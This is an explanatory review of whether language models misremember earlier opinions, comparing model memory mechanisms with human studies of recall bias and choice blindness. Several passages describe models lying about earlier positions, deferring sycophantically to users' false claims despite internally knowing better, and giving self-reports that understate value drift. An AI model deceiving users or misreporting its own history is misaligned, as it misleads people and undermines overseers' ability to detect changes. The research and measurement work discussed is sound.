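# Do Language Models Misremember Their Own Earlier Positions?

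## What it means for a model to misremember a position

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions of value and opinion as well as questions of fact. A model may soften a view when a user argues with it, and further training may change its views. People whose opinions have changed often recall having held the new opinion all along. Whether language models make the same error depends partly on what they have in place of memory, which differs a lot from human memory.

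Suppose a user asks a model how strongly it agrees, from 0 to 100, that eating meat is wrong when other food is available, and the model answers 70. They argue for ten turns, the user asks again, and the model answers 40. The user then asks what number the model gave at the start, and it answers 46.

A *position*, or stance, is the answer that a model or person gives to a question of value or opinion, as a choice or a rating. *Drift* is a change in position between two measurements, whatever caused it. The case contains an earlier position (A0 = 70), a current position (A1 = 40) and a recalled position (R = 46), which is what the model later reports as its earlier stance. *Recall bias* is the share of the distance from the earlier to the current position by which the recalled position has moved:

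recall bias = (A0 − R) / (A0 − A1) = (70 − 46) / (70 − 40) = 24 / 30 = 0.8

The model's account of its starting point has moved four-fifths of the way to where it ended up. Other answers would have given other values:

| Recalled position (R) | Recall bias | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | −0.2 | The model overstates how far it moved |
| 70 | 0 | The recall is accurate |
| 55 | 0.5 | The recalled position lies halfway to the current one |
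| 46 | 0.8 | The case above |
| 40 | 1 | The model reports its current position as its original one |
| 34 | 1.2 | The recalled position lies beyond the current one |

The ratio works the same way when a position drifts upward. It is undefined when there was no drift and unreliable when the drift was small. If a model moves from 70 to 68 and recalls 66, the bias is 2, although the recalled number is only four points from the original.

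Drift itself is common when a user applies pressure. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), the verdict stayed the same from the first turn to the fifth in only 31.5% of the 289 conversations.

This report defines a position as an answer rather than an inner belief because a model's internal representations can change with the role it plays. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a role play in which two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The model's internal representation of what is factual flipped back and forth with the side it was playing, which the paper attributes to role-playing rather than a deeper change in belief. Outward measures can also disagree, since a model can give ground on one argument in a dialogue without changing its rating of the topic as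 much. *To Manipulate or Not* (2026) therefore treats the two as separate outcomes. For the same reason, A0, A1 and R are comparable only if all three are asked for in the same form.

### What a model has in place of memory

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces another sequence. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in brains and AI systems, sorts what the model can draw on into three kinds: its weights, its context window and external storage.

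A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They hold what the model has learned about language and the world. An ordinary conversation doesn't change them, so when the model answers 70, that answer isn't stored in its weights.

The context is the text that the model can read when it produces its next word, including any of its own earlier replies that are still there. *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide for developers, compares it to a "working memory", separate from the training data. OpenAI tells developers that each text generation request is "independent and stateless". A conversation feels continuous because the surrounding software sends the earlier turns again with each new message. So when the user in the example asks about the starting number, the model receives a transcript that includes the 70, unless something has removed it.

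Even then, part of the record can be missing. Many models write out their reasoning before they reply. Anthropic's newer models keep that reasoning in the context by default, but for older models, the company's system removes it from earlier turns. A model may therefore still see the 70 it gave but not the reasoning that led to it.

The surrounding software can also save notes between conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that builds memories from a user's past chats and revises them over time, so that a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. These notes cover the user's plans and preferences, not the opinions the model expressed. A developer could store the model's positions in the same way, and the model would then depend on whatever the notes contained.

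### Three situations

What a model can know about its earlier position depends on where the record of it is.

**When the earlier answer is still in the context**, the model only has to read it, so answering 46 with the 70 visible would be a strange mistake. But seeing the earlier answer can also influence the position the model takes next, so it may alter A1 as well as R. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models tend to stick with an earlier answer when they can see it and it appears as their own. When the experimenters attributed the answer to a different model, the models changed their answers 33.2% of the time with it visible and 31.3% with it hidden, a difference that was not significant.

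**The software has removed, summarised or altered the earlier answer.** The context has a maximum size, so some chat interfaces drop the oldest turns. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes another method, compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary that Claude writes. Recent turns can stay word for word, but an opening rating of 70 is among the oldest. The summary might preserve the number, reduce it to "the assistant broadly agreed", or leave it out. OpenAI's compaction produces an encrypted item that is not meant for human readers, so an outsider cannot check what it kept.

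The full transcript often survives in storage, but as Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context Compaction Theory*, the software stops sending it to the model, so the model can't see whatever compaction discards. They put 15,000 items in the context of Anthropic's compaction service, told it that they would later test only whether a given item was in the set, and found an error rate close to that of random guessing. A single rating is far easier to keep than 15,000 items, so the experiment is better evidence of how badly compaction can fail than of how often it would lose an opinion.

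Rewriting can also distort what it keeps. In an example from *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a woman's plan to build an academy was stored as a statement that she was already building it. Across three models, replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate on later questions by 84 to 93 percentage points. If a faulty summary gives the starting number as 46, a model that repeats 46 has read its record correctly, and the error is in the record. Someone can also falsify the record on purpose, for instance with a *prefill*, which is text they place in the model's reply as if the model had written it.

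**The change was in the weights.** Companies update their models after release, and businesses adapt them through *fine-tuning*, which is further training that changes the weights. Suppose a model answers 70 in March and a fine-tuned version of it answers 40 in June. Fine-tuning leaves no transcript, so the June version has nothing to look up when a user asks what it thought in March. Whether its weights preserve a usable trace of the old position is an open question. Researchers may be better placed than the model to recover that position, because they can later question a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment in training. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. With access to such a copy, researchers can measure A0 directly and compare it with what the newer model reports.

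### Misremembering, lying, deferring and guessing

A *retrospective report* is a statement about what one thought, chose or valued at an earlier time. It can come from *retrieval*, which means reading the earlier position from a stored trace, or from *reconstruction*, which means inferring it from present evidence and assumptions. A report's accuracy does not establish which process produced it. For example, a model that has lost its opening answer might still work out "about 70" from the arguments it made in the second turn.

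There must also have been an earlier position to recall. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a guessing game. A user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and to reply only "DONE". Several turns later the user asks for the number, and the model answers 7. If the game were run many times with all randomness switched off until the last reply, the model would be in the same state in every run up to that point, yet its final answers could differ. The model therefore had not settled on 7 before it answered. Similarly, a model may not have held an opinion that it never stated. In the meat example the 70 is written down, so the model can recall it correctly or incorrectly.

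A model *misremembers* a position when it presents a false account of its earlier position as a memory, without intending to deceive. This is one form of *confabulation*, which also includes inventing reasons. Several other causes could produce the same 46.

A model that misreports its earlier position could be lying. *Telling FIBS* (2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false. Under Shkolnikov's stricter definition of deceit, the output must misrepresent information the system has, and the system must intend both to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective. A model's beliefs are hard to identify, partly because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, they change easily with context. It is more practical to vary the model's incentive to lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) separates a model's rate of false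 answers when it has been set up to lie from its rate in ordinary use, which the paper counts as hallucination. If a model misreports its starting position mainly when it would benefit from looking consistent, that suggests lying. If it misreports just as often with nothing to gain, faulty recall is the more likely explanation.

Or the model could be deferring to the user. Had the user asked, "You started at about 45, didn't you?", the model might have agreed even with the 70 still visible. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied this kind of agreement in twelve models and traced it to a small set of internal components that carry a signal meaning roughly "this statement is wrong". Silencing those components in one small model, Gemma-2-2B, raised its rate of agreement with users' false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on facts barely changed (69% to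 70%). The model still had the knowledge but had stopped acting on it. Agreement on matters of opinion used the same components in a different way, so the finding applies only partly to positions. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), which is closer to the question of recall, found that models that reliably corrected a calm false statement about their earlier choice gave up that choice under mild social pressure. A test of memory therefore has to ask an open question that doesn't suggest a number.

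A model that has no record of an earlier conversation and answers, "I can't see that conversation, but I would probably have said about 46", has not misremembered, however far off the number is. It would be misremembering if it presented the same guess as a recollection. A model that correctly reports a change, as in "I said 70 at first, and I'm now at 40", has not misremembered either, and the change may have been justified.

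### Why the error matters

Asking a model whether its values have been stable is about the easiest way to check, and developers already ask their models related questions. Anthropic has committed to interviewing models about their own development and use when it retires them, and it included self-reports and automated interviews in its welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models. A more reliable method is to compare a model's behaviour before and after a change, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. This requires either the old version or measurements taken from it, and a business that rents a model from its developer may have neither.

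There is some reason to doubt a model's answer. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate states such as their own wellbeing and interest during conversations, and compared the ratings with measurements taken inside the models. The ratings tracked the internal state after the question much more closely than the state before it, because the question had shifted the state. The models were small or mid-sized, and the study covered moods rather than moral positions, but the result suggests that a model's report about itself can reflect its state when asked more than its state during the period the question is about.

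A model with a higher recall bias would report less of its own drift. The drift it reports is R − A1, which equals the true drift multiplied by (1 − recall bias). In the meat example, the model moved 30 points but reports moving 6. At a recall bias of 1, the reported drift is zero however far the model has moved, so a model with entirely new values and a model that never changed would both report stable values.

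## How people recall attitudes that have changed

People also underreport how much their attitudes have changed. Since at least 1970, researchers have recorded people's attitudes, waited for them to change or changed them deliberately, and then asked what the original answers had been. They can measure the error in each recollection by comparing it with the recorded answer. In most of these studies, people remembered their old attitudes as more like their current ones than they were.

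### Experiments that changed people's minds

People who argue for a view they reject often move toward it. Bem and McConnell (1970) used this effect to shift participants' attitudes in the laboratory by having them write essays against their own views. The initial attitudes that participants later recalled correlated highly with their final attitudes. Bem and McConnell concluded that the two felt identical to participants, who hadn't noticed any change. A later experiment instead supported the explanation that the order of the questions encouraged people to give matching answers.

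Goethals and Reckman (1973) got a more dramatic result when they studied high school students' views on busing, the practice of sending children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to promote racial integration. According to PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, the students first gave their opinions on several social issues. A couple of weeks later, supporters and opponents of busing discussed it in separate groups. Each group included someone working for the experimenters who had prepared persuasive arguments for the other side, and both groups changed sides.

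The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original opinions. Former opponents of busing remembered being much more favourable to it than they had been, and former supporters remembered opposing it. The students also said that the discussion hadn't significantly changed their views and had, if anything, confirmed them. A control group that skipped the discussion remembered its original opinions accurately, so ordinary forgetting over two weeks can't explain the errors.

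Wolfe and Williams (2018) found the same pattern when people simply read something. The topic was whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, on which they expected students to have mild and varied opinions. Jarrett (2017) reports in *We're surprisingly unaware of when our own beliefs change* that over two hundred undergraduates took part across two experiments. They rated their belief from 1 (completely disbelieve) to 9 (completely believe). Several weeks later, they read a text of several pages that argued for or against spanking, rated their belief again and tried to recall their first rating.

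Students who read a text that contradicted their initial view moved toward the text's position, and their recollections of that initial view were closer to their new belief than to their old one. The error did not depend on how well they had understood or remembered the text. In the second experiment, students also listed arguments on both sides, but The Journalist's Resource reports that this did not predict how accurately they recalled their initial view. Jarrett cautions that the beliefs were mostly moderate and that people might remember extreme or deeply held views better.

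### Surveys that followed people over time

Laboratory persuasion is quick and somewhat artificial, but surveys that re-interview the same people can catch attitude changes that happen on their own. *Stability and change in political attitudes* (Markus, 1986) used interviews with the same Americans in 1973 and 1982. In 1982, people gave their current political attitudes and tried to recall their 1973 answers. Their recollections resembled their 1982 attitudes more than their actual 1973 answers.

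Researchers surveyed 602 Americans in May 2016, 414 of them again just before the US presidential election, and 329 in January 2017. Participants rated Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders on a slider from 0 (completely unfavourable) to 100 (completely favourable). In the second and third surveys, they gave their current ratings and then tried to reproduce their ratings from the previous survey.

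When the researchers put the old and current ratings into one statistical model, the current rating was the better predictor of what people recalled. In the second survey, it had a standardised coefficient (a measure of predictive strength) of 0.58, against 0.37 for the rating that people were trying to remember. The third survey's figures were almost the same, at 0.59 and 0.38.

Participants were better at remembering which candidate they had supported. About 90% of Democrats correctly recalled whether they had backed Clinton in the primary. Among Republicans who had preferred someone other than Trump, 25% wrongly recalled preferring Trump, while 13% of Trump's early supporters wrongly recalled preferring someone else, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can change their rating of a candidate by ten points and still support the same one, so testing only whether they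 remember their choice may miss errors in how they remember their ratings.

People might remember better if they had a reason to try. In *Hindsight Bias and Trust in Government*, Herz, Kistler and colleagues (2022) paid people for accurate recall. On March 15, 2020, near the start of the Covid-19 outbreak in the United States, they asked people how strict the government's restrictions should be. The questions covered travel, social distancing in the worst-affected states and nationwide, and whether existing measures went too far or not far enough. In mid-April, 805 of the respondents returned and tried to recall their March answers, earning 25 cents for each correct one. They also said what they now thought the government should have done in March.

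On a combined scale from 0 (least strict) to 1 (most strict), people's average preference rose from 0.61 to 0.76. They recalled their original preference as 0.70 on average, so they remembered wanting stricter rules than they actually had.

Herz and colleagues treat this as a case of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to believe, once an outcome is known, that it was evident from the beginning. They measured it for each person with an index:

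hindsight bias = |updated − original| − |updated − recalled|

The index is positive when the recollection is closer to the updated view than the original was. The averages above give an index of 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09, but the mean of the individual scores was 0.12. Unlike recall bias, which is a share of the drift, the index is an amount on the scale, so it doesn't become enormous when someone has barely changed their mind.

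The Covid study also tested the objection to Bem and McConnell's experiment. Herz and colleagues randomly assigned some people to give their updated view before recalling the old one, and the rest to recall first. The index was 0.145 for people who gave their updated view first and 0.106 for people who recalled first. Stating the current opinion first made the error about 36% larger, but most of the error was there even when people recalled first. In the 2016 election survey, everyone gave their current ratings first, so question order probably inflated the bias there.

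In *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections*, Boeltzig, Schubotz and colleagues (2026) found that people's recollections of their election predictions shifted away from the actual result. Seven days before the 2024 US presidential election, they asked people who they thought would win, among other questions. About a week after Trump defeated Kamala Harris, 243 of these people tried to recall their answers. On a scale from 1 (definitely Harris) to 7 (definitely Trump), the average prediction had been 4.03 and the average recollection was 3.60. On average, they remembered being more confident in Harris than they had been, whereas hindsight bias would have shifted their recollections toward Trump.

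On fairness, the two groups of voters differed. Trump voters thought the election had been much fairer than they had expected, and they recalled having expected a fairer election than they had predicted. Harris voters thought it had been less fair than they had expected, yet their recalled predictions also rose slightly. (The paper's abstract describes Harris voters as recalling a less fair prediction, but the means in its results show a small increase.)

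The published averages allow a rough calculation of recall bias for several of these groups:

| Group and question | Drift (A1 − A0) | Error in recall (R − A0) | Recall bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid restrictions, all respondents (0 to 1) | +0.15 | +0.09 | 0.60 |
| Democrats who had not backed Clinton, rating Clinton (0 to 100) | +8.5 | +4.9 | 0.57 |
| The same Democrats, rating Trump (0 to 100) | −4.8 | −2.6 | 0.55 |
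| Republicans who had backed Trump, rating Trump (0 to 100) | −6.9 | −3.7 | 0.53 |
| Trump voters, fairness of the 2024 election (1 to 7) | +2.14 | +0.64 | 0.30 |
| Harris voters, fairness of the 2024 election (1 to 7) | −0.63 | +0.18 | −0.29 |

These are ratios of group averages, which can hide individuals who moved in opposite directions. Still, the ratios for the attitude ratings in the table are a little above one half, but the predictions about fairness do not follow the same rule.

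### Ross's account: inferring the past from the present

In 1989, the psychologist Michael Ross proposed an explanation for both kinds of error. He argued that people hold implicit theories about which of their attributes stay the same and what sorts of events change them, and that they use these theories to reconstruct their own histories.

Suppose a voter who now rates a candidate at 50 tries to remember the rating they gave six months ago. They start with their current attitude, because it is easiest to find, and then consider whether they have any reason to think it has changed. If they believe their political opinions are stable and nothing notable has happened, they infer the old rating was also about 50. If they have just watched the candidate perform badly in a debate, they may infer they used to be more favourable and answer 65.

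People will recall an old attitude accurately if their theory of how stable it was is right. But they often assume more stability than there was, and so recall the old attitude as too similar to the new one. Wolfe and Williams offered a similar explanation for their results. They suggested that people use the information at hand and may miss a change because they assume that their beliefs are stable.

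Ross's account also implies that people who expect to have changed should exaggerate the change. Conway and Ross (1984) tested this with a study-skills course. After students rated their own skills, the experimenters assigned some to the course and others to a waiting list. The course did not improve grades, but students who took it expected to have improved, and they created that improvement by remembering their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. Students on the waiting list showed no such bias.

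This error gives a negative recall bias, so a test that checks only for recollections too close to the present would miss it.

Later work suggests that people's theories about personal change affect how they see their past. People who believed that personal qualities can change were more critical of their distant past selves, including when experimenters had induced that belief. However, these studies measured how people judged their past selves and did not check their recollections against a record.

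None of Ross's steps requires a stored memory of the original answer. An outsider who knew the voter's current rating and shared the voter's theory of change could arrive at the same 50 or 65. To show that someone is remembering, a researcher therefore needs evidence that the person's recall is more accurate than this outsider's guess.

### Self-perception and the wish to be consistent

Bem had a different explanation, *self-perception theory*. It holds that people often infer their own attitudes as an observer would, from what they have done and in what circumstances. They do this when their internal evidence is, in Bem and McConnell's words, "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". Someone who has just written an essay against a policy may conclude that they must oppose it. Because they have only just worked out this attitude and have no clear sense of an earlier one, they don't experience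 any change.

This fits the essay experiments well. It is less helpful for the Covid study, where the respondents hadn't argued for anything and had mostly just lived through a month of the pandemic. It also doesn't explain by itself why students on a study-skills course would remember a past that was *less* like the present. Ross's account covers both cases, because it says that people start from their current attitude, whatever its source, and can infer that their past was different.

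The two accounts agree that people have less need to infer their original attitude when they can easily recall it. Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, makes the related point that whether an attitude inferred from current cues influences later judgments presumably depends on how accessible the initial attitude and the information behind it are. There is a hint of this in the study by Boeltzig and colleagues, whose participants recalled almost perfectly which candidate they had *wanted* to win (an average of 3.67 before the election and 3.66 in recall). But 86% had chosen one end of the scale or the other before the election, and a wish that strong was unlikely to have changed in two weeks, so the result can't show whether people would remember it correctly after a change.

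Alternatively, people may misremember because they want to have been consistent. This idea is close to *cognitive dissonance* theory, in which people feel discomfort when they act against their attitudes and relieve it by changing the attitudes. In principle, reminding people of their initial attitude should distinguish dissonance from self-perception. Dissonance theory predicts that a reminder will increase attitude change because it makes the conflict harder to ignore, while self-perception theory predicts less change because the reminder supplies the missing internal evidence. Greenwald (1975) reviewed tests of this kind and judged them inconclusive.

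Proponents of both theories have usually assumed that people remember what they did. *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction* tested this assumption with patients who had amnesia. After choosing between items, the patients came to like the chosen items more and the rejected ones less, as people with normal memory do, even though they couldn't remember choosing. So people's attitudes can shift to fit actions they have forgotten, which leaves them little reason to suspect that their attitudes have shifted.

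The recall studies provide some evidence that a wish for consistency doesn't fully explain the bias. In the 2016 election survey, people who said they valued consistency showed no more bias than others, although the researchers measured this with only three questions. Herz and colleagues considered whether their respondents were trying to look consistent to the experimenters. If so, people who recalled their old view first should have adjusted their updated view to match it, but they did not. Conway and Ross's students exaggerated how much they had changed, which made them look less consistent.

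Other motives are harder to rule out. The students might have recalled their earlier skills as worse than they were so that they could believe the course had helped and justify the time they spent on it. Boeltzig and colleagues suggest that Harris voters remembered being more optimistic than they had been because this helped to explain how bad they felt a week after losing. Ross's account could also explain that result, if the voters assumed that such disappointment must have followed high hopes.

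People's theories of change may not be fixed either. The psychologist Anne Wilson writes that people tend to have a favourite belief about whether traits can change, but she can think of cases in which her own beliefs "flip-flop". If people pick whichever theory suits them at the time, inference and motivation are hard to separate. The study-skills experiment is therefore strong evidence against the idea that people always make the past match the present, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they remember what they would like to be true.

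### Noise, coarse scales and guessing

Some of the apparent bias could come from the way researchers measure attitudes. People may answer the same question differently at different times, even when nothing has changed. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) describe earlier work by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that answers to some survey questions varied almost at random over the years. Zaller and Feldman (1992) point out that two measurements cannot distinguish real change from random fluctuation. They add that surveys with three to five rounds suggest almost all the instability is random.

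This can produce a recall bias even when a person's attitude hasn't changed. Suppose their usual view is 60, but they happen to answer 70 in May. In October they answer 60 and recall having said 60 in May. Their recall bias is (70 − 60) / (70 − 60) = 1, the same as for someone who changed their attitude and recalls the old one as identical to the new one. Yet 60 is a fair description of what this person thought in May.

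The problem is worse when researchers pick out people with extreme first answers. Some of those answers were extreme by chance, so the next ones tend to be closer to the average, an effect called *regression to the mean*. This effect could explain the changes in two rows of the table. Trump's early supporters first rated him highly and later rated him lower, while Democrats who had preferred someone else first gave Clinton fairly low ratings and later gave her higher ones. The same Democrats' ratings of Trump are better evidence, because they fell from 12 out of 100 to 7, further from the middle.

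Noise also weakens two of the findings above. In the spanking experiments, students who changed more also made larger memory errors. But the change and the error are both calculated from the first rating, so one stray first rating inflates both. In the 2016 survey, noise in the old ratings would make them look like weaker predictors of the recollection than they were, and make the current ratings look like stronger ones. The gap between 0.58 and 0.37 is therefore probably too large.

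The Covid result is much harder to explain this way. Random errors in the March answers would largely cancel out across 805 people, so accurate recollections would have averaged about 0.61, not 0.70. The busing experiment is also hard to explain this way, because the control group recalled its first answers accurately even though they were just as noisy as everyone else's.

Coarse scales add a smaller problem. On a nine-point scale, a student who moves from 6 to 5 and remembers either number gets a recall bias of 0 or 1, with nothing in between. Someone who remembers being "mildly in favour" may have to choose somewhat arbitrarily between 6 and 7. These errors mostly average out in a large group, except near the ends of the scale, where there is room for error in only one direction. The bias also appeared in the 2016 survey, which used a 101-point slider.

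Finally, people who have forgotten their answer might be guessing. If they guessed the middle of the scale, anyone whose attitude had moved toward the middle would seem to show recall bias. But in the Covid study, such guesses would have pulled the average down from 0.61 toward 0.5, and it went up instead. Guessing the middle also doesn't explain why some former supporters of busing recalled opposing it.

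Someone who has forgotten their earlier answer but knows that their opinions rarely change should make an educated guess close to their current view, and a payment for accuracy rewards them for doing so. Ross describes much the same process. A recall bias above zero therefore doesn't show that a person has reasoned badly.

Many people seem to take such guesses for memories. In the 2016 survey, participants rated their recollections from "completely guessing" to "completely accurate". The more confident participants' recollections followed their current attitudes slightly more closely. In the last round, the researchers explained how current attitudes can distort memories of old ones and asked participants whether this might have happened to them. Only 24% of the 326 people who answered acknowledged any possibility that it had.

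## Choice blindness and invented reasons in people

In the recall studies, people misremembered their original answers, which stayed unaltered on file. Other psychologists have altered the record itself. They let someone make a choice, secretly swap it for the option the person rejected, and then ask the person to explain the swapped choice. Many people don't notice the swap, an effect called *choice blindness*, and give reasons for a choice they never made.

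### The swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, first demonstrated this with photographs of women's faces. Each of their 120 participants saw 15 pairs. On three of the pairs, the following happened:

1. The experimenter held up two photographs, with a copy of the opposite face hidden behind each one.
2. The participant pointed to the face they found more attractive.
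3. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, using a sleeve to cover the original.
4. The participant picked up the card, which showed the face they had rejected, and explained why they had chosen it.

The experimenters also asked for reasons on three ordinary pairs, so that they had genuine explanations for comparison.

The researchers left out two people who saw how the trick worked. The other participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) as they happened. Afterwards, the experimenters asked everyone increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed something pick out the swapped photographs. Including these later claims, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. People who had unlimited time to choose noticed more often than people who had two or five seconds. The similarity of the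 two faces made no difference. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have caught a swap like this.

Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as long, detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some participants named a feature that only the substituted face had. Someone who had picked a blonde woman but was shown a dark-haired one might say they chose her for her dark hair, which can't have been the reason. Others described the face they had really chosen, for example by praising the woman's smile when the woman in the substituted photograph wasn't smiling. These people evidently retained some trace of their original choice, although they hadn't noticed the swap. Many remarks, such as "she has a nice face", could have applied to either woman.

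### Moral opinions and pensions

A preference between two strangers' faces is hardly a conviction, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the same thing with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park in Sweden and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles, and the rest rated current issues such as government surveillance of email.

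The statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed different wording underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be *permitted* to. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now had the opposite meaning.

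Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. In all, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. By their unanimous judgment, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once.

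People can also miss a swap without adopting the view it implies. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, had people divide an imaginary pension among three to six funds. About five seconds later, the experimenters showed them the portfolio with one fund replaced. Of the 98 people in the analysis, 24.5% noticed when the new fund was similar to the old one. Those who missed this swap later faced another, with a fund much riskier or safer than the one they had chosen, and 33.8% of them noticed.

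McLaughlin and Somerville found that, among people who noticed nothing, 20% of responses implied a significant change in preferences, while 62% kept to the original preferences. The effect was weaker than in the moral survey, perhaps because only one item in the portfolio was false. Someone who wanted a cautious pension could overlook a risky fund and still explain why they favoured caution.

### False answers that changed later attitudes

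In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether a false record has any effect after the conversation ends. They ran the experiment twice, with 140 and then 232 participants. People used a tablet to rate 12 political statements, including a proposal to return Swedish schools to national control, on a scale from 0 to 100. The tablet then displayed four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the midpoint, so someone who had answered 75 might see a mark at 25.

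Half the participants only read each answer aloud and said what it meant. The others also had to explain why they held that view. All participants could press a button to change an answer that looked wrong, and they did so for about half of the altered answers. Everyone rated the issues again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

The estimates below combine both experiments. They give the average shift, in points, from the original rating toward the false one.

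| Response to the false answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected it, no reasons requested | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected it, reasons requested | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Accepted it, no reasons requested | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted it, reasons requested | 30.3 | 20.2 |

Many people changed sides after accepting a false answer. A week later, their rating was on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original one in 41% of cases in the first experiment and 47% in the second. For answers that the tablet had not changed, the figures were 12% and 17%.

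The table isn't a fair test by itself, because people were more likely to accept a false answer when they had been less confident in the original. But the tablet chose at random which answers to alter, so a fair test is to compare all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, with the unaltered ones. This comparison shows that the false record changed people's attitudes. Ratings shifted 12 or 13 points more for altered answers within the session, and about 5 to 7 points more after a week.

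The evidence that arguing for the false answer adds to the effect is weaker. Participants who had to give reasons corrected more of the false answers (53% against 44% in the first experiment, and 56% against 46% in the second), so the ones they accepted may have been on issues where they were easier to sway. Across all altered answers, asking for reasons added only about three points, which wasn't statistically significant in either experiment. People who argued for longer also didn't shift further after accepting a false answer.

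Other studies suggest limits to the effect. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found that people's preferences among faces shifted shortly after a swap, but Strandberg and colleagues note that the shift had disappeared a week later. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, altered people's answers just before Argentina's 2015 presidential election and then told them that their views were closer to those of the candidate they opposed. None of the 56 people they tested face to face switched candidates. In an online version that 3,106 people completed, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group, a difference that was not significant. An earlier Swedish experiment had shifted voting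 intentions, so the result may depend on the country or on how fiercely contested the election is.

### The recall studies in reverse

In the recall studies, people's attitudes changed from A0 to A1, and their recalled position R shifted toward A1. In choice blindness studies, the experimenter gives people a false R, and A1 then shifts toward it.

Suppose a participant answers 75, accepts a false answer of 25, and later gives a rating of 45. That is a shift of 30 points, about the average for people who had to give reasons. If they still believe they first answered 25, their recall bias is (75 − 25) / (75 − 45) = 1.67.

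Either way, the person's current attitude and their account of the past end up closer to each other than they would be if the account were accurate. A researcher who measured both only at the end couldn't tell which had changed first. The two effects might also reinforce each other, since a person whose attitude has shifted toward a false answer has more reason to believe they gave it.

Strandberg and colleagues explain their result with Bem's self-perception theory, in which people who believe they gave an answer infer that they hold the corresponding view. The researchers also suggest that people may combine a memory of the original answer with the false one. If people weighted the two equally, their new rating would fall halfway between them, which is roughly where it fell a few minutes after the swap. The original answer would then still be in memory and affect the new rating, even though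 the person had accepted a false account of it.

### Whether people know their own reasons

Psychologists doubted people's explanations of their own behaviour long before the photograph-swapping experiments. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments, and that when asked why they did something, they draw on common-sense theories about what usually causes such behaviour.

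In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers favoured those further to the right, and picked the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether it could have influenced them, nearly all said no.

Nisbett and Wilson also pointed out that outsiders who only hear a description of a situation tend to guess the same reasons that participants give. As with Ross's account of recall, a reason that an outsider could have guessed is poor evidence that the participant found it by introspection.

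The stockings study shows a bias only in the totals. It can't prove that a particular shopper was wrong about their reasons, since some shoppers may have preferred the rightmost pair for a reason other than its position. The face experiment can prove this for an individual, such as the person who cites dark hair after choosing a blonde. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a way to revive the work in Nisbett and Wilson's article, which was much cited but had not led to a line of research.

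Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the main defence of verbal reports in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that a report's accuracy depends on what the researcher asks for and when. People can accurately report information they are attending to, such as the intermediate results while they multiply two numbers in their heads. They can often report it shortly afterwards too, while a trace remains in memory. But when people are asked why they did something, they may need information they never attended to, and then they have to infer an answer.

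By this standard, people may answer "Why did you choose her?" wrongly, but they should find "Which one did you choose?" easy a few seconds after choosing. Choice blindness suggests that people can get even the second question wrong, but the experimenters never asked it. They presented the wrong option as the person's choice and waited for an objection, so someone who remembered the right one could still have said nothing.

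### Whether people really fail to notice

People may notice that an answer has been changed but say nothing out of politeness. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tried to reduce this by telling participants that the researchers had no moral agenda and would not argue with anyone's opinions. People taking a survey also have an easy excuse for correcting an answer, and those who did so typically said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

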